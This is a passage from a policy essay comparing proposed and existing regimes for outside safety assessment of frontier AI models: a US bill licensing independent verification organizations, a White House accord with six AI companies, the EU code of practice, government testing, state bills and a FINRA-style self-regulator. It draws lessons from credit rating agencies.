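where B is the expected benefit, p the chance of the disaster and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $500 billion and a 4% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $400 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse to accept that risk, especially those who would share in the disaster but not the profits.

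The standard also makes the assessor's job harder. A rating agency had to estimate the chance of default and how much investors would recover. An IVO would have to estimate a new technology's benefits as well as its risks, and a laboratory that tests models for dangerous skills has no special ability to estimate benefits. The developer would have plenty of optimistic forecasts to offer, and an IVO that accepted them without checking would repeat the agencies' mistake with loan data.

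The bill leaves the choice of methods to the IVOs, each of which must submit a plan with its proposed tests and a way to keep them up to date. This flexibility is the strongest reason to prefer licensed private assessors to a fixed government checklist, since Congress could hardly write a test that would still be useful in three years. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors can also bring a wider range of expertise. But it points out that evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure are still notoriously difficult to design, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An IVO could therefore follow an approved plan carefully and still give false assurance.

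An IVO may hire specialists for parts of the work, such as assessing biological risks, but remains responsible for the whole report. This is a practical way to deal with the shortage of organizations that can test everything.

### Who would pick the IVO, and who could punish it

The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO that the Under Secretary has licensed, so the government controls the list and the developer chooses from it. The bill doesn't state who pays, though a company that retains an assessor normally does. It explicitly bans results-based pay only for the yearly audit, and it leaves the rules on IVO funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

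A developer that sees the IVOs' plans or knows their reputations could therefore shop for the most lenient one. The bill sets no minimum contract term, so the developer could also replace a strict IVO after one report. The government would still have that report, which is some protection, but other IVOs would see that the strict one had lost the contract.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could limit the damage. If she ordered these at random and assigned them to a different IVO, the scheme would be much more like the one that made pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require her to do either.

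The bill departs most from the rating rules on supervision. Before issuing a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an IVO's plan is adequate. She must also revoke the license if, for example, the IVO's methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, or models it approved turn out not to meet the standard. Weil's objection that IVOs need an expert regulator still applies, though the bill partly addresses it by providing for expert panels to advise on licenses.

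An IVO can keep its license after approving a bad model if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is fair, but it gives the IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and false alarms are not among the grounds for revoking its license. Pressure to please the client would discourage it from listing so many, but there is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to produce the right level of caution.

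Revocation may also be hard to use. If only two IVOs have licenses, removing one would leave every very large developer dependent on the other. The bill would give early warning by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. If no qualified organization applies, there would be no review, but also no stall like the bond market's in 2010, because the duty to retain an IVO begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client.

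The bill almost removes an IVO's liability for catastrophes. People harmed by a model it assessed could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal duties could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Companies that lost only money or property could not sue.

Some protection is reasonable, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any small evaluator and few would enter the business without a limit on liability. Fear of lawsuits may also have made corporate bond ratings too cautious after 2010. But the immunity goes further than those reasons require, because it would also block property damage claims against an IVO that deliberately lied. The bill forbids knowing misrepresentation by IVOs, but its fines apply to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its license, and other federal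 laws against false statements might apply, but the lawsuits that cost S&P and Moody's more than $2 billion would have no close equivalent for catastrophic losses.

### Emergency orders, state law and the bill's prospects

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable each time the Secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

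This power makes the rest of the bill more credible. Ordinary violations of the audit and IVO rules carry fines of up to $1 million a day, which is about 22% of daily revenue for a company that barely qualifies as very large. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is less than 1%, so it would take the threat of losing a product far more seriously.

The emergency power doesn't depend on an IVO's verdict, and an IVO's approval doesn't protect a developer from an emergency order or ordinary lawsuits. Approval is therefore much less valuable to a developer than an investment-grade rating was to an insurer, which reduces the incentive to buy it.

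The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for safety disclosures, incident reports and outside audits. Illinois could probably no longer enforce its audit rule, though lawyers might argue about whether the rule counts as "new". A single set of rules would save developers from conflicting requirements but remove a chance to compare approaches. If the federal standard has a flaw, every large developer's assessor will share it, as CDO arrangers shared the flaws in S&P's software.

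If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if it were signed on January 1, a developer's first report from an IVO might not arrive until the end of 2028. The Under Secretary would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the developer could then have another year to retain an IVO.

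### The White House accord

The administration chose a faster route on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page agreement that he called "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement keeps the US on a path of self-regulation.

The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also bring in an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, and an independent board committee must receive the reports.

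In early December, the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

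The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve and meet its commitment even if the audit produced no findings in 2027. The published commitments don't name any auditors. Anthropic might be able to count METR or Accenture as its auditor, since the accord's wording on auditors doesn't seem to exclude existing partners.

In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House promises controls that monitor models "around critical areas". The companies and the government had not fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An auditor would therefore start work before they had fully decided what the controls must cover.

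No government body can make the companies do better. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force in charge has no statutory authority. Each company's board will receive the findings, but the accord doesn't promise the public a report, and directors may have their own reasons to withhold bad news.

The accord also asks for an "independent" auditor but, as Desai complained, doesn't define one. The SEC similarly left the NRSRO label undefined. The harm is limited for now because no rule gives the auditor's verdict legal force. It would be much more serious if a later law rewarded companies for passing an accord audit without first defining an independent auditor.

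False assurance could come sooner. Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is assessing. Her suggestions include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the assessor's work. These are sensible and would be easy to add to an audit contract.

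The accord's main advantage is speed. Its first auditors should be in place about three months after the signing, whereas the Illinois law's first audit duties begin almost 18 months after its signing. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, calls the accord only "a start" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord also mentions possible future laws. If the companies publish their first audits, those laws could draw on experience of what auditors need to see. Otherwise, the accord will have protected against little more than a developer's honest failure to notice that its own controls are broken.

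### The EU code of practice

The EU instead attached a detailed but voluntary code of practice to a binding law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they have done so by following the safety chapter of the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

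The code requires independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already been suitably assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

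Both exceptions are understandable. Testing every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and requiring an evaluator when none can be found would block releases needlessly. Under the first exception, though, the developer makes the initial judgment about whether two models are similar enough, and models can differ in ways that earlier tests didn't measure. The second could reward a developer for offering evaluators too little time or money, because if nobody qualified accepts, the developer may end up with no outside evaluation. A regulator would need to examine the terms offered as well as the failed search.

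The code better protects evaluators from retaliation. Signatories promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Unless an exception applies, signatories must also give evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including those with few safeguards. The developer still selects the evaluators, and the code creates no body to license them or recheck their work.

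The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, many times the largest single fine available in Illinois. European supervisors can also fine rating agencies, but their fines have usually been small, so the maximum is a poor guide to what companies will actually pay.

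### Testing by the government

The US government also tests models directly, which removes both the fee and the developer's choice of assessor. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a broader arrangement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and that the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objections.

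*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that under the resulting framework, companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release. The threshold for identifying these models is classified. Government testers have expertise in weapons and access to intelligence that private evaluators lack, so they are well placed to judge the most sensitive risks. Stein and colleagues recommended direct public involvement for similar reasons.

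Thirty days is enough to find some dangerous skills but probably too little to rule out hidden ones. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the threshold or knowing whether a particular model crossed it. A government isn't necessarily neutral, especially if it uses the models or wants American companies to lead in AI. A company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

### Smaller experiments in the states

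California's SB 813 would have given assessors' verdicts the most legal weight. As introduced in 2025, the bill let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models and gave certified developers a defense in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Accounts conflict on whether the bill failed or survived in a different form.

Certification would have been a regulatory license in Partnoy's sense. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost it $200 million a year and certification to halve that, it could pay an assessor up to $100 million a year without losing money. Supporters argue that protection from lawsuits would persuade developers to accept scrutiny they could otherwise refuse. They may be right, but the supervisor would then have to make sure the verdicts were accurate.

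The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditor misconduct. A register would make it easier to spot an auditor with a pattern of complaints, though it wouldn't prevent lenient audits.

Connecticut has planned a pilot program for IVOs, and Virginia has planned a study of the idea. A small trial is a good start if the state records enough to learn from it, including how often a second assessor reaches the same verdict. Connecticut's new AI law also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*. This may help auditors, since employees can point them to records they wouldn't have known to request. The law's exact wording determines whether it protects someone who speaks to a private assessor.

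### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Another plan would create an industry standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that nearly every American securities broker dealing with the public must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects their businesses, and can fine or expel them. It gets much of its money from members' fees, but the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

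A private body is attractive for its expertise, since it can pay more than a government agency and recruit from the companies it oversees. It can also update technical standards without waiting for Congress. It could fill several gaps in the White House accord, for example by defining who counts as an independent auditor and listing the "critical areas" that every audit must cover. It might also set a minimum scope for audits, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for an easy one.

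The danger of capture is greater in AI than among brokers. FINRA can expel a firm without threatening its own survival because it has thousands of members, but a body with only six large members might not be able to. Membership would have to be compulsory, as it effectively is for brokers, and a government agency would need the power to reject weak rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' proposal to keep industry money out of defining "safe" and "tested" would also help, but it is hard to reconcile with a body that depends on members' fees.

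FINRA is also an imperfect model for supervising assessors, because it oversees brokers and not the accountants who audit them. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee auditors of public companies. The board inspects audit firms' files and can discipline the firms, and public companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory levy. A similar body for AI could recheck evaluators' tests and examine their judgments even if developers still chose their own evaluators.
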